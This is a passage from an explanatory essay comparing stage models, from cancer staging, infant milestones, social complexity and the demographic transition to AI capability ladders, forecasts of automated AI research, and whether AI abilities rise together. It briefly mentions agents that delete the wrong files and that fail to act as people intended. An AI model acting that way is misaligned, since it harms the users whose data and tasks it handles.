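| IIB | To the bowel's outer surface (T4a) | None | 64.9% |
| IIC | Into neighboring organs (T4b) | None | 55.3% |
| IIIA | No further than the muscle layer (T1–T2) | 1 to 6 | 87.3% |

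Stages IIIB and IIIC cover deeper tumors that have spread to lymph nodes and shallow tumors that have spread to many nodes. Any cancer that has spread to distant organs is stage IV, whatever its T and N categories.

Doctors rely only on the consequence claim, that a patient's stage predicts survival, and don't need the order claim. A small tumor that has spread to the liver is at stage IV even if it never grew through the bowel wall or reached a lymph node. A patient diagnosed at stage I may have surgery and never reach stage II. Doctors estimate either patient's chances from how long earlier patients with similar findings lived, regardless of the route the tumor took. They also don't assume that T, N and M advance together, since they record each one separately.

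### Redrawing the stages when patients don't fit

Patients at stage IIIA did about as well as those at stage I and much better than those at stage IIC, contrary to the pattern in the rest of the table. Other researchers had found the same thing, whether or not patients received additional treatment such as chemotherapy. According to Pan and colleagues, the eighth edition gives too much weight to a few affected lymph nodes and too little to the depth of the tumor.

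The committee's experts have therefore proposed new groupings for the ninth edition that give tumor depth more weight and count separate deposits of tumor in the surrounding fat. When Pan and colleagues restaged the Sydney patients under the proposal, survival fell from each stage to the next, although the differences among the three earliest stages could have been due to chance. Patients with shallow tumors still lived longer if the cancer had reached their nodes or formed deposits than if it had not. The new groupings obscure this pattern because stage IIB combines only 170 such patients with 1,327 who had deeper tumors, so the smaller group has little effect on the stage's average.

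Experts draw stage boundaries to fit past patients, so a fair test needs new patients, as in the Sydney study. Researchers have run similar checks on other cancers, with mixed results. In *Validation of IASLC 9th edition TNM classification for lung cancer*, survival at stages IIA and IIB differed clearly under the ninth edition but not under the eighth. But *A single-center external validation and refinement of the 9th TNM staging system* (2026) reports that patients with stage IIIA tumors of the thymus, a gland in the chest, did better than those at stage II.

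Lung cancer stages clearly predict prognosis better than giving every patient the same forecast, but they leave a lot unexplained. *Future Perspectives on the TNM Staging for Lung Cancer* reports that the eighth edition accounts for 68.3 percent of the variation in prognosis when doctors stage patients from scans and other tests before treatment, and 46.9 percent when they stage them from tissue removed in surgery. The seventh edition, which had fewer stages, accounted for 67.5 and 45.7 percent, so the finer divisions hardly helped.

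Survival figures also apply only to the edition that produced them. *Out with the old* (2025) describes a group of lung cancer patients whom researchers staged under both the eighth and ninth editions. Median survival at stage IIIA was 143 weeks under the eighth edition and 119 under the ninth, because some patients had changed stage. The median for the whole group was 110 weeks under both.

### Six milestones on the way to walking

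A baby's progress toward walking is closer to what most people mean by stages. For the *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006), trained fieldworkers regularly visited 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States until they were two years old. The World Health Organization then estimated the range of ages at which healthy children reach six milestones:

| Milestone | 1st percentile (months) | 99th percentile (months) | Width of window (months) |
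|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting without support | 3.8 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Hands-and-knees crawling | 5.2 | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| Standing alone | 6.9 | 16.9 | 10.0 |
| Walking alone | 8.2 | 17.6 | 9.4 |

About 90 percent of the children reached the five milestones other than crawling in the same order. This is good evidence for the order claim because the fieldworkers followed the same children over time, but part of the order is close to true by definition, which makes the result less impressive. Five milestones can come in 120 orders, but only ten remain if a baby has to stand with help before she can stand alone or walk with help, and has to do both of those before she can walk alone.

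Crawling doesn't fit the sequence as well, and 4.3 percent of the children never crawled on their hands and knees. Some babies scoot on their bottoms or roll instead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer considers crawling a useful milestone, according to Healthed's *Babies almost all try crawling*. Babies need strength and balance to walk, but they can evidently develop both without crawling.

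The order of the milestones doesn't predict well when a child will reach each one. A parent whose daughter has just learned to stand alone can expect her to walk soon, but the window for walking alone is more than nine months wide. The windows are more useful for noticing when a child is late. Only about 1 percent of healthy children are still not walking alone at 17.6 months, so a doctor who meets one has a reason to look for a problem. *The satisfactory growth and development at 2 years of age* (Villar and colleagues, 2018) checked four of the milestones in a later international group and found that more than 97 percent of the children fell within the WHO ranges. Babies born early walked about a month late by their actual age, but fitted the ranges well when the researchers counted age from the due date.

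Neither the windows nor the order depends on a common quantity. The study didn't test whether children who walk early do better later in life, so it supports the claim about consequences only as a reason for screening.

### Do societies acquire traits in order?

Anthropologists have had more success finding a fixed order over several thousand years than Rostow had in two centuries of economic growth. In the 1960s Robert Carneiro began applying Guttman's test to cultural traits. *Measurement of Cultural Complexity* (Murdock and Provost, 1973) describes how he ranked 100 societies by which of several hundred traits they had. Carneiro never published the database behind this work. Hrncir (2024) reports that researchers recently found it in the archives of the American Museum of Natural History, and that the latest version lists 618 traits for 72 societies.

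Carneiro thought that societies had acquired traits in the order they appear on such a scale. Peregrine, Ember and Ember tested this in *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution* (2004) on 289 archaeological cases and 15 traits. The traits ran from pottery and domesticated plants or animals, through metalworking and social classes, to writing and money. Reproducibility was 0.968, compared with 0.709 for guessing the most common result. They then followed eight regions through time, including Mesopotamia, the Nile valley and highland Peru, and the traits appeared mostly in the predicted order. In five of the eight, though, people had domesticated plants or animals before they made pottery, which the scale puts first.

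Some of this order also follows from the definitions. The scale lists densities of more than one person and more than 25 people per square mile as separate items, and a society can't have the second without the first. The same is true of communities of over 100 people and towns of over 400. But the definition of writing doesn't require metalworking to come first. Peregrine and colleagues also found some support for the coherence claim, since metalworking, social classes, towns and states tended to appear together.

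### One dimension of social complexity

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) tested the coherence and common-quantity claims with a much larger set of variables. It covered 414 societies from 30 areas over the last 10,000 years, and combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, such as population, levels of government, writing and money. All nine were correlated, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88. A single weighted combination of them, the first principal component, accounted for 77.2 percent of the variation. *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026) reports that the figure in Turchin's 2025 book is 79 percent for 536 societies.

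The researchers also made predictions that could have failed. They left out one region of the world at a time, used the others to work out how each characteristic depends on the rest, and estimated the characteristics of the societies they had left out. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. In most of the world, then, someone who knows a society's size and form of government can make a good guess about its writing or its roads. But these predictions are about the same society at the same time, not about whether or when it will become more complex.

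Critics have questioned both the data and the conclusion. Historians often don't know whether an ancient society had a particular feature, and Turchin and colleagues filled such gaps with statistical estimates. *Reply to Tosh et al* answers three critics of this method by pointing out that the results held up under different ways of handling missing data. Missing data can still be a serious problem, though. A 2019 paper in *Nature* by members of the same project treated missing evidence of belief in moralizing gods as evidence that people had no such belief. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* says that they retracted the paper, but that a corrected and extended analysis supports their main findings.

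The 414 cases are also less independent than they look. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) reports 285 societies and 414 data points in the same analysis, which suggests that some societies appear in more than one century.

Their main objection is that one dominant component can hide a sequence. A straight line drawn through a long, shallow wave accounts for almost all of the variation in the position of its points, but it misses the wave. Shin and colleagues examined the second component, which explains only 6 percent of the variation, and found that societies typically grew in size first, then improved their writing, record-keeping and money, and then grew again. They think a society eventually becomes too large to manage without better information. This pattern was nearly universal in the Old World areas but not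 in the Americas, where the Inca ran a vast empire without writing.

It's still unclear whether societies form distinct levels. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorted 271 societies into two broad types containing five smaller groups. Shin and colleagues also saw two clusters along the main component, but concluded these were probably an artifact of when each area's records start and how long they run. If they're right, complexity is a reasonable common quantity, but the borders between its levels are as arbitrary as those between height bands.

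### The fall in birth rates

Demographers, unlike archaeologists, made forecasts. Their stage model, the demographic transition, starts with high birth and death rates. Better food and medicine reduce deaths, so the population grows quickly. Couples later have fewer children, growth slows, and both rates end up low. By the 1940s much of Europe had gone through these changes, and demographers such as Frank Notestein, who directed Princeton's Office of Population Research, expected other countries to follow.

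They were right that birth rates would fall. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1950s and have fewer than half as many now, and birth rates have fallen on every continent. The forecast was risky when most people in Asia, Africa and Latin America still had large families, and extending the existing trend would not have predicted the fall. Their claim about the order of the changes has also held up fairly well. France is a well-known exception, since its birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, at about the same time as its death rate and long before most of its people lived in cities.

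The forecasts of population size were much worse. In 1945 Notestein projected that the world's population would grow from about 2.2 billion to 3.3 billion by 2000, but it reached about 6.1 billion. Death rates in poorer countries fell much faster than he expected, while birth rates there stayed high for decades. Assuming that growth would continue at roughly its interwar rate of 1 percent a year would have given a better forecast, about 3.8 billion. He projected 176 million people for North America, which had over 310 million in 2000. He had not foreseen the baby boom, which happened after the United States had supposedly completed the transition. American women went from having just over two children each in the late 1930s to almost four in the late 1950s. The model also didn't predict how far birth rates would fall. Many demographers expected them to settle at about two children per woman,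 but in South Korea the rate fell from about six in 1960 to 0.7 in 2023.

Later forecasters did far better. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. The National Academies calculate that this was 3.6 percent too high. The UN's later projections for that year were off by 1 to 7 percent. The stages explain only part of this accuracy, because the UN also had better data and could count the children who would soon become parents. Extending the 1950s growth rate, as now estimated, from 1958 would have given about 6.5 billion, an error of about 7 percent.

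### What made these forecasts work, and whether AI allows it

A scheme can predict what comes next only if its earlier levels are prerequisites for later ones. Babies can't walk until they can support their own weight, so they reliably stand first, but they can skip crawling. Cancer staging doesn't need prerequisites because doctors use it to predict survival, not the next stage. Some AI abilities do have prerequisites. A system that can complete a week-long software project must be able to do most of the shorter tasks it contains. Prerequisites are harder to find between different kinds of ability. The first version of ChatGPT could write a fluent essay but often failed to multiply two four-digit numbers, although children learn to multiply years before they write good essays.

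A stage scheme can predict outcomes only if people check its stages against them and redraw the stages that don't fit. This is the biggest difference between cancer stages and technology readiness levels. Doctors move the boundaries when patients at a supposedly later stage live longer than those at an earlier one, while engineers still use much the same nine levels as in 1995, despite mixed evidence that the levels predict costs and delays. AI developers could do what doctors do for common outcomes, such as how often a model with a given test score finishes a customer's task or deletes the wrong files. They can't do this for catastrophes, because safety thresholds are meant to prevent the first one, whereas cancer researchers have thousands of deaths to learn from.

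Calibration also requires many comparable cases. Turchin and colleagues had fewer societies than one Sydney hospital had cancer patients, and Rostow had only twenty countries. Companies have released hundreds of AI models, but the most capable ones come from a few developers who use similar methods and overlapping data, so ten models may provide much less evidence than ten patients. The cases must also stay comparable over time. Doctors have defined the main lymph node categories in lung cancer the same way since 1987, although the ninth edition splits one of them in two. *Validation of the 9th Edition of the TNM Classification* (2026) notes that these categories still separate patients with better and worse prospects. AI developers have changed their training methods several times in the past decade, so a pattern among older models may not hold for newer ones.

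Finally, the most accurate of these forecasts are about groups. The Population Reference Bureau explains that population projections are less accurate for single countries than for the world, because errors for different countries tend to cancel out. A doctor can expect about 83 of 100 patients at stage I to be alive in five years without knowing which ones. An AI company can similarly forecast how many of next month's million coding requests its model will complete. But governments and safety teams mostly want to know what the next leading model will be able to do, and that forecast is about a single case, with no others to offset a mistake.

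## The AI capability ladders and whether their order has held

Since 2023, AI companies, independent researchers and international organizations have published stage models for AI systems. These *capability ladders* define each level by what a system can do. Most lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the mental work people can. AI has advanced so quickly that we can already compare some of the ladders with later events.

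### Percentiles and breadth

In a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed Levels of AGI, which grade a system by comparing its performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. An "emerging" system at least matches an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They also separate narrow systems from general ones, which have to reach the level on most non-physical tasks. On this scale, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only emerging.

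The order of these levels holds by definition, since nobody can beat 99 percent of programmers without beating half of them. Morris and colleagues don't make the coherence claim. They said that chatbots in 2023 were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics, and they wanted developers to publish each model's mix of levels. We can't use their levels to predict the order in which a system gains particular skills, which they warned could matter for safety, for example if it learned a lot of chemistry before it could reason well about ethics.

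Morris and colleagues did predict consequences for particular levels. They expected expert AGI to displace many workers, and most extreme risks to appear at the top two levels. They also predicted how capable AI would need to be for different uses, and thought fully autonomous assistants would probably require exceptional AGI or superintelligence. That prediction looks like a failure, because companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and nobody has shown that the underlying models beat 99 percent of skilled adults at most mental tasks. However, Morris and colleagues assumed that a fully autonomous system would reliably act as people intended and know when to ask for help, which today's agents often don't. They also allowed that uneven abilities might make more autonomy possible on particular tasks. These two qualifications make it hard to say what would have counted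 as a failure.

It's equally hard to say what level the best models are at now, because Morris and colleagues didn't choose a set of tasks or say what share of them a system has to pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, calls the levels a first step and proposes testing ten mental faculties separately. It also changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This makes the 50th percentile much easier to reach on a coding task, because most adults can't program.

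### A separate ladder for each domain

In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which have five levels in each of nine domains, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and robotics. The OECD put the best language models at about level 3 in language and ChatGPT-4o at level 2 in social interaction. Like the psychologists who revised Piaget's theory, the OECD does not assume that one level describes abilities in every domain.

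Each domain's scale still depends on the coherence claim, though, because each level combines several abilities. In problem solving, the OECD found that language models could handle problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could solve. In social interaction, it placed both ChatGPT-4o and Aibo, Sony's robot dog, at level 2. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body, while Aibo had a body and some social perception but was worse at solving social problems. Their shared level therefore doesn't show which one to use for a particular job.

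In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rank AI agents by generality and rate other properties, such as autonomy, separately. An agent that can do many kinds of task can also do a few, so this order, too, is nearly true by definition. They caution that a general-purpose technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions.

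Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets the most exact thresholds, on a scale from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 (full AGI). To reach AAI-2, a system has to keep improving itself for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain. Unlike Kardashev's scale, which measured one quantity, this one combines several. A follow-up a few weeks later, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), requires a system to pass a threshold in every family of abilities. It also describes AAI-2 differently, as a broadly capable assistant with a short memory, and mentions self-improvement only at AAI-4. Since Chojecki moved self-improvement up two levels within a month, the scale is probably not a reliable guide to when AI systems will achieve it.

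### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI makes the order claim more directly. In July 2024 it showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress toward AI that can outperform people. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, executives said the company was at level 1 and about to reach level 2. They considered the scheme a work in progress and might still change it. The definitions reached the public in two versions, a short one in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, and a fuller one in the Bloomberg article:

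| Level | Short version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Uses conversational language | Can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Solves problems at a human level | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
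| 5. Organizations | Can do the work of an organization | Can do the work of an organization |

Under the short version, the levels had already been reached out of order when OpenAI announced them. AlphaFold was helping biologists with their research by 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so level 4 arrived before level 1. During 2023, developers connected language models to web browsers and other software, which let them take actions more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI could reply that it meant only general-purpose systems, which would exclude AlphaFold but not the language models that could use a browser.

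The order holds up better in the fuller version. ChatGPT came first, and o1 then beat people with doctorates on a test of difficult science questions. It is still an open question whether agents that can work for days came before innovators.

### Altman's forecasts and the proofs of 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put dates on some of these abilities in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the least likely part of the work was over. His forecasts, quoted in full in Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, begin with agents that could do real cognitive work, which he thought had already arrived. He thought systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He therefore expected agents before innovators, as on OpenAI's ladder, which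 doesn't include robots.

The forecast for 2026 came true. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up," meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

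How much credit Altman deserves depends on what he meant by a novel insight. A month before his essay, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. If that counts, his forecast was already true when he made it. If he meant a solution to a major open problem, the forecast was risky and he was right. People may also disagree at the end of 2027 about whether his forecast for robots came true, because robots already vacuum floors and weld cars.

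The ladder probably didn't contribute much to the forecast. Altman could see what OpenAI's researchers were working on, and AI systems had been improving quickly at mathematics for several years. Someone who simply expected that improvement to continue might also have predicted new results in 2026.

### Innovators before dependable agents?

The Navier–Stokes result meets the fuller definitions of both level 3 and level 4, because the agents worked for more than three and a half days and produced something new. We could also argue for level 5, since 10,000 agents worked together and few companies have that many employees. But most organizations also have to decide what to work on, deal with customers and correct mistakes that no computer can detect.

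If we require agents to be dependable on ordinary work, the order looks reversed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the length of tasks that AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, that length is about 20 times longer than in a widely used set of tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. For typical internal tasks at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than in METR's set. If AI could do ten-hour tasks in METR's set half of the time, it could do 200-hour tasks that are easy to check but typical tasks of only three to five hours, a gap of about 40 to 60 times.

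The reason is probably that developers can use unreliable systems when the results are easy to check. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and the check shows which one. A method that works once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly work at least once in 10,000. An agent that answers a company's mail doesn't have this advantage, because somebody would have to read all ten replies to find the good one, and a bad reply may already have gone out. Redwood Research measured software tasks, but the same reasoning should apply to proofs that a computer can check.

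The proofs also don't clearly show that AI has reached level 4, because neither version of OpenAI's definition specifies how much human help is allowed. Alpöge has described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer can confirm that both proofs are correct, but not who had the important ideas. If people did, we might say AI aided in invention, which is enough for the short version of level 4 but perhaps not for the fuller one.

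The term "agent" is no clearer. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own work and tool use. A coding assistant that chooses which files to open but needs correcting every few minutes could count as an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under OpenAI's. AI solved famous mathematical problems before it became dependable at everyday office work, but whether this breaks OpenAI's order depends on definitions the company hasn't published.

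### Levels or separate applications

Soon after the levels became public in 2024, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that reasoning, acting, innovating and running an organization are separate applications or paths, so there is no reason to expect them in that order. Many people can work independently for days without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate. Grocery stores and taxi companies often have no employees with doctorates, and most of these businesses never invent anything. He thought OpenAI's next major model might be able to innovate without being able to work alone for several days, or do the work of an organization without being able to innovate. He suspected that the levels were mainly marketing, and he objected to calling them "human-level" because a system that does the work of a whole organization is already beyond any one person.

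Manheim's examples are about people, and AI could have prerequisites that people don't. A system that can't reason will probably make too many mistakes to work alone for days, and OpenAI released reasoning models before its more capable agents. But for levels 3 to 5 his doubts look justified, because AI made important discoveries while it was still unreliable at many tasks that an ordinary employee can do.

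A capability ladder can be useful without predicting anything. Morris and colleagues wanted to give researchers and policymakers "a common language," and they cited the standard levels of driving automation as a model. A level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area. Waymo launched driverless taxis at level 4 without first selling a level 3 car. The levels remained useful, because a regulator who hears "level 4" still knows that the car may have nobody at the wheel.

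The driving levels work because two people who look at the same car will usually agree on its level. People who look at the same AI system can disagree about whether it is AGI because they define AGI differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Of the five kinds of definition he checked it against, only the kind based on performance supported it. He did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer models. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Altman said that people would probably disagree even about the year in which AGI arrived. Axios pointed out that the terms in OpenAI's levels,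 such as "reasoning," could be just as hard to define as AGI.

OpenAI also planned to share its levels with investors, who presumably want to know what the company will achieve next. If it uses the levels to tell them, it can't defend the levels as only a vocabulary.

### Milestones with dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, openly uses its milestones to make predictions. The first is the *automated coder*, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which arrives when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. These definitions are more precise than OpenAI's, although they depend on choices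 that companies don't have to make.

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The authors said that events in it moved faster than their median forecasts. Their dates have since moved a lot:

| Forecast made | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the automated coder in late 2029 |
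| April 2026 | He moved it to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 |

The milestones stayed in the same order throughout. Most of that order is close to true by definition, since AI that beats top experts at virtually everything must also beat them at AI research. The group did change its estimate of how fast AI was improving. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast date for the automated coder earlier, mainly because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than the group had assumed.

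The group knew that this method had problems. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's engineers, or whether any length would be enough. They preferred using *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assuming that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, and this gain of 0.5 doubles every six months. After three doublings, or 18 months, the gain is 4 and engineers are five times as fast. If automated coding requires an uplift of ten rather than five, it takes about 25 months. But if the gain takes a year to double, even an uplift of five takes three years. In this example, being wrong about the doubling time changes the date more than being wrong about the required uplift.

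### How one estimate moved the date to 2027

The November change came mainly from a METR study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined score about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

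Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which they calculated was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November. The group had the milestones in a sensible order but badly underestimated the pace.

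They then made new forecasts of when AI would reach the superhuman AI researcher milestone, each calculated from a rate of improvement. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste," its ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that engineers reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 once they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 estimate.

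The milestones do matter in one important way in the full model. AI that automates some research speeds up the rest, so progress toward one milestone brings the next one closer. Rostow also expected growth to cause more growth, but he gave no reliable way to predict when this would start. The AI Futures Project estimates the size of the effect, so evidence could show that its model is wrong. If companies automated most of their coding but their research didn't get any faster, the group would have to change the model.

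The starting estimate is less certain than the dates make it look. METR estimated speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult it assumed the test questions were. If the true figure is 1.1 and AI still accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has sped up progress by only 8 percent, and much of the reason for moving the date disappears. METR thought growth in computing power couldn't explain the speedup, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) notes that the public report omits the detailed evidence. The study also covered only one company.

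We also don't know how accurate such forecasts usually are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, found that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge its methods. The review also shows how much the wording of a milestone can affect the forecast. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Companies need time to adopt new technology, but 69 years seems too long when machines would already do the work better.

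We should at least know soon whether the November forecast was right. It will have failed if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. The group stated that exception in advance but did not say how long a delay would have to be to count.

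## Whether AI abilities rise together

A capability ladder that assigns an AI system a single level relies on the coherence claim, because users learn little from the level unless the abilities assigned to it arrive together. Piaget's version of this claim fit children poorly, although a long battery of his tasks could still rank them reliably. Similarly, AI models that do better on one test usually do better on most others, but a model that answers every question correctly on a children's math test may do no better than chance when it has to rotate a shape.

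### One strong general factor

AI researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard's scores on twelve benchmarks, ranging from academic questions to paid professional work. The 96 entries with complete scores came from 89 models, because the leaderboard lists some models at several settings. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. One general factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75 percent of all the variation, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same leaderboard.

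In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounts for 66 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent for people's scores on intelligence tests. They suspected that the AI tests were too similar, making the factor look stronger than it is. With a more varied set of tests, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest component accounts for only about half of the variation. Even so, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

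The general factor also helps predict how a model will score on a particular benchmark. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and estimated the models' scores on it from other information. Release date and scale accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the hidden scores. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77 percent, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. So a model's other scores are a much better guide for a buyer than its age and size. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the eleven benchmarks always included the other three economic ones.

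### Why scores rise together

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, just as a wide range of ages strengthens the correlations among children's tests. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the general factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five older benchmarks, and the share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the general factor remained strong in both analyses.

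Epoch AI offers two explanations for why AI abilities might rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but abilities that nobody has worked on should improve only in the deep one.

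The evidence on which world we live in is weak. After removing general ability, Epoch AI found a second, borderline significant component. Models that score high on it are good at operating software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

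Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, using 60 models and a less strict rule for counting factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such differences partly to test collections that don't cover all the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

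### High correlations and wide gaps

Even a perfect correlation across models is compatible with a very uneven profile in each of them. Here are invented scores for three models:

| Model | Exam questions | Rotating shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 15 |
| C | 90 | 20 |

The two tests correlate perfectly, and model C is the best at both. But every model scores at least 60 points lower on rotating shapes than on exam questions, and the gap grows as the models improve. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because researchers first rescale each test by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Adding a person who scores 30 on the exam and 95 on the shapes would change the correlation from 1 to about −0.91.

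The general factor therefore supports comparisons between models. If model C beats model B on ten tests, C will probably beat B on an eleventh. A ladder usually implies the stronger claim that a system at the expert level in law and programming is also near that level in abilities nobody has tested. To check that, we have to compare each model's scores with people's scores, one ability at a time.

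### How AI came to be called jagged

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at tasks people find intellectually demanding while struggling with perception and movement, which people find easy. The description of AI abilities as "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. GPT-4 helped them with most of the tasks, but on one task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. The consultants had trouble telling when to trust GPT-4 because its abilities didn't match their sense of which tasks were difficult.

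A *jagged profile* is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that, measured relative to people, is far more uneven than a person's would be. A calculator is uneven by any standard, since it can multiply but can't write poetry. A model that does worse at calculus than at counting would have an ordinary human profile, because people also find calculus harder.

### Children's tasks given to AI

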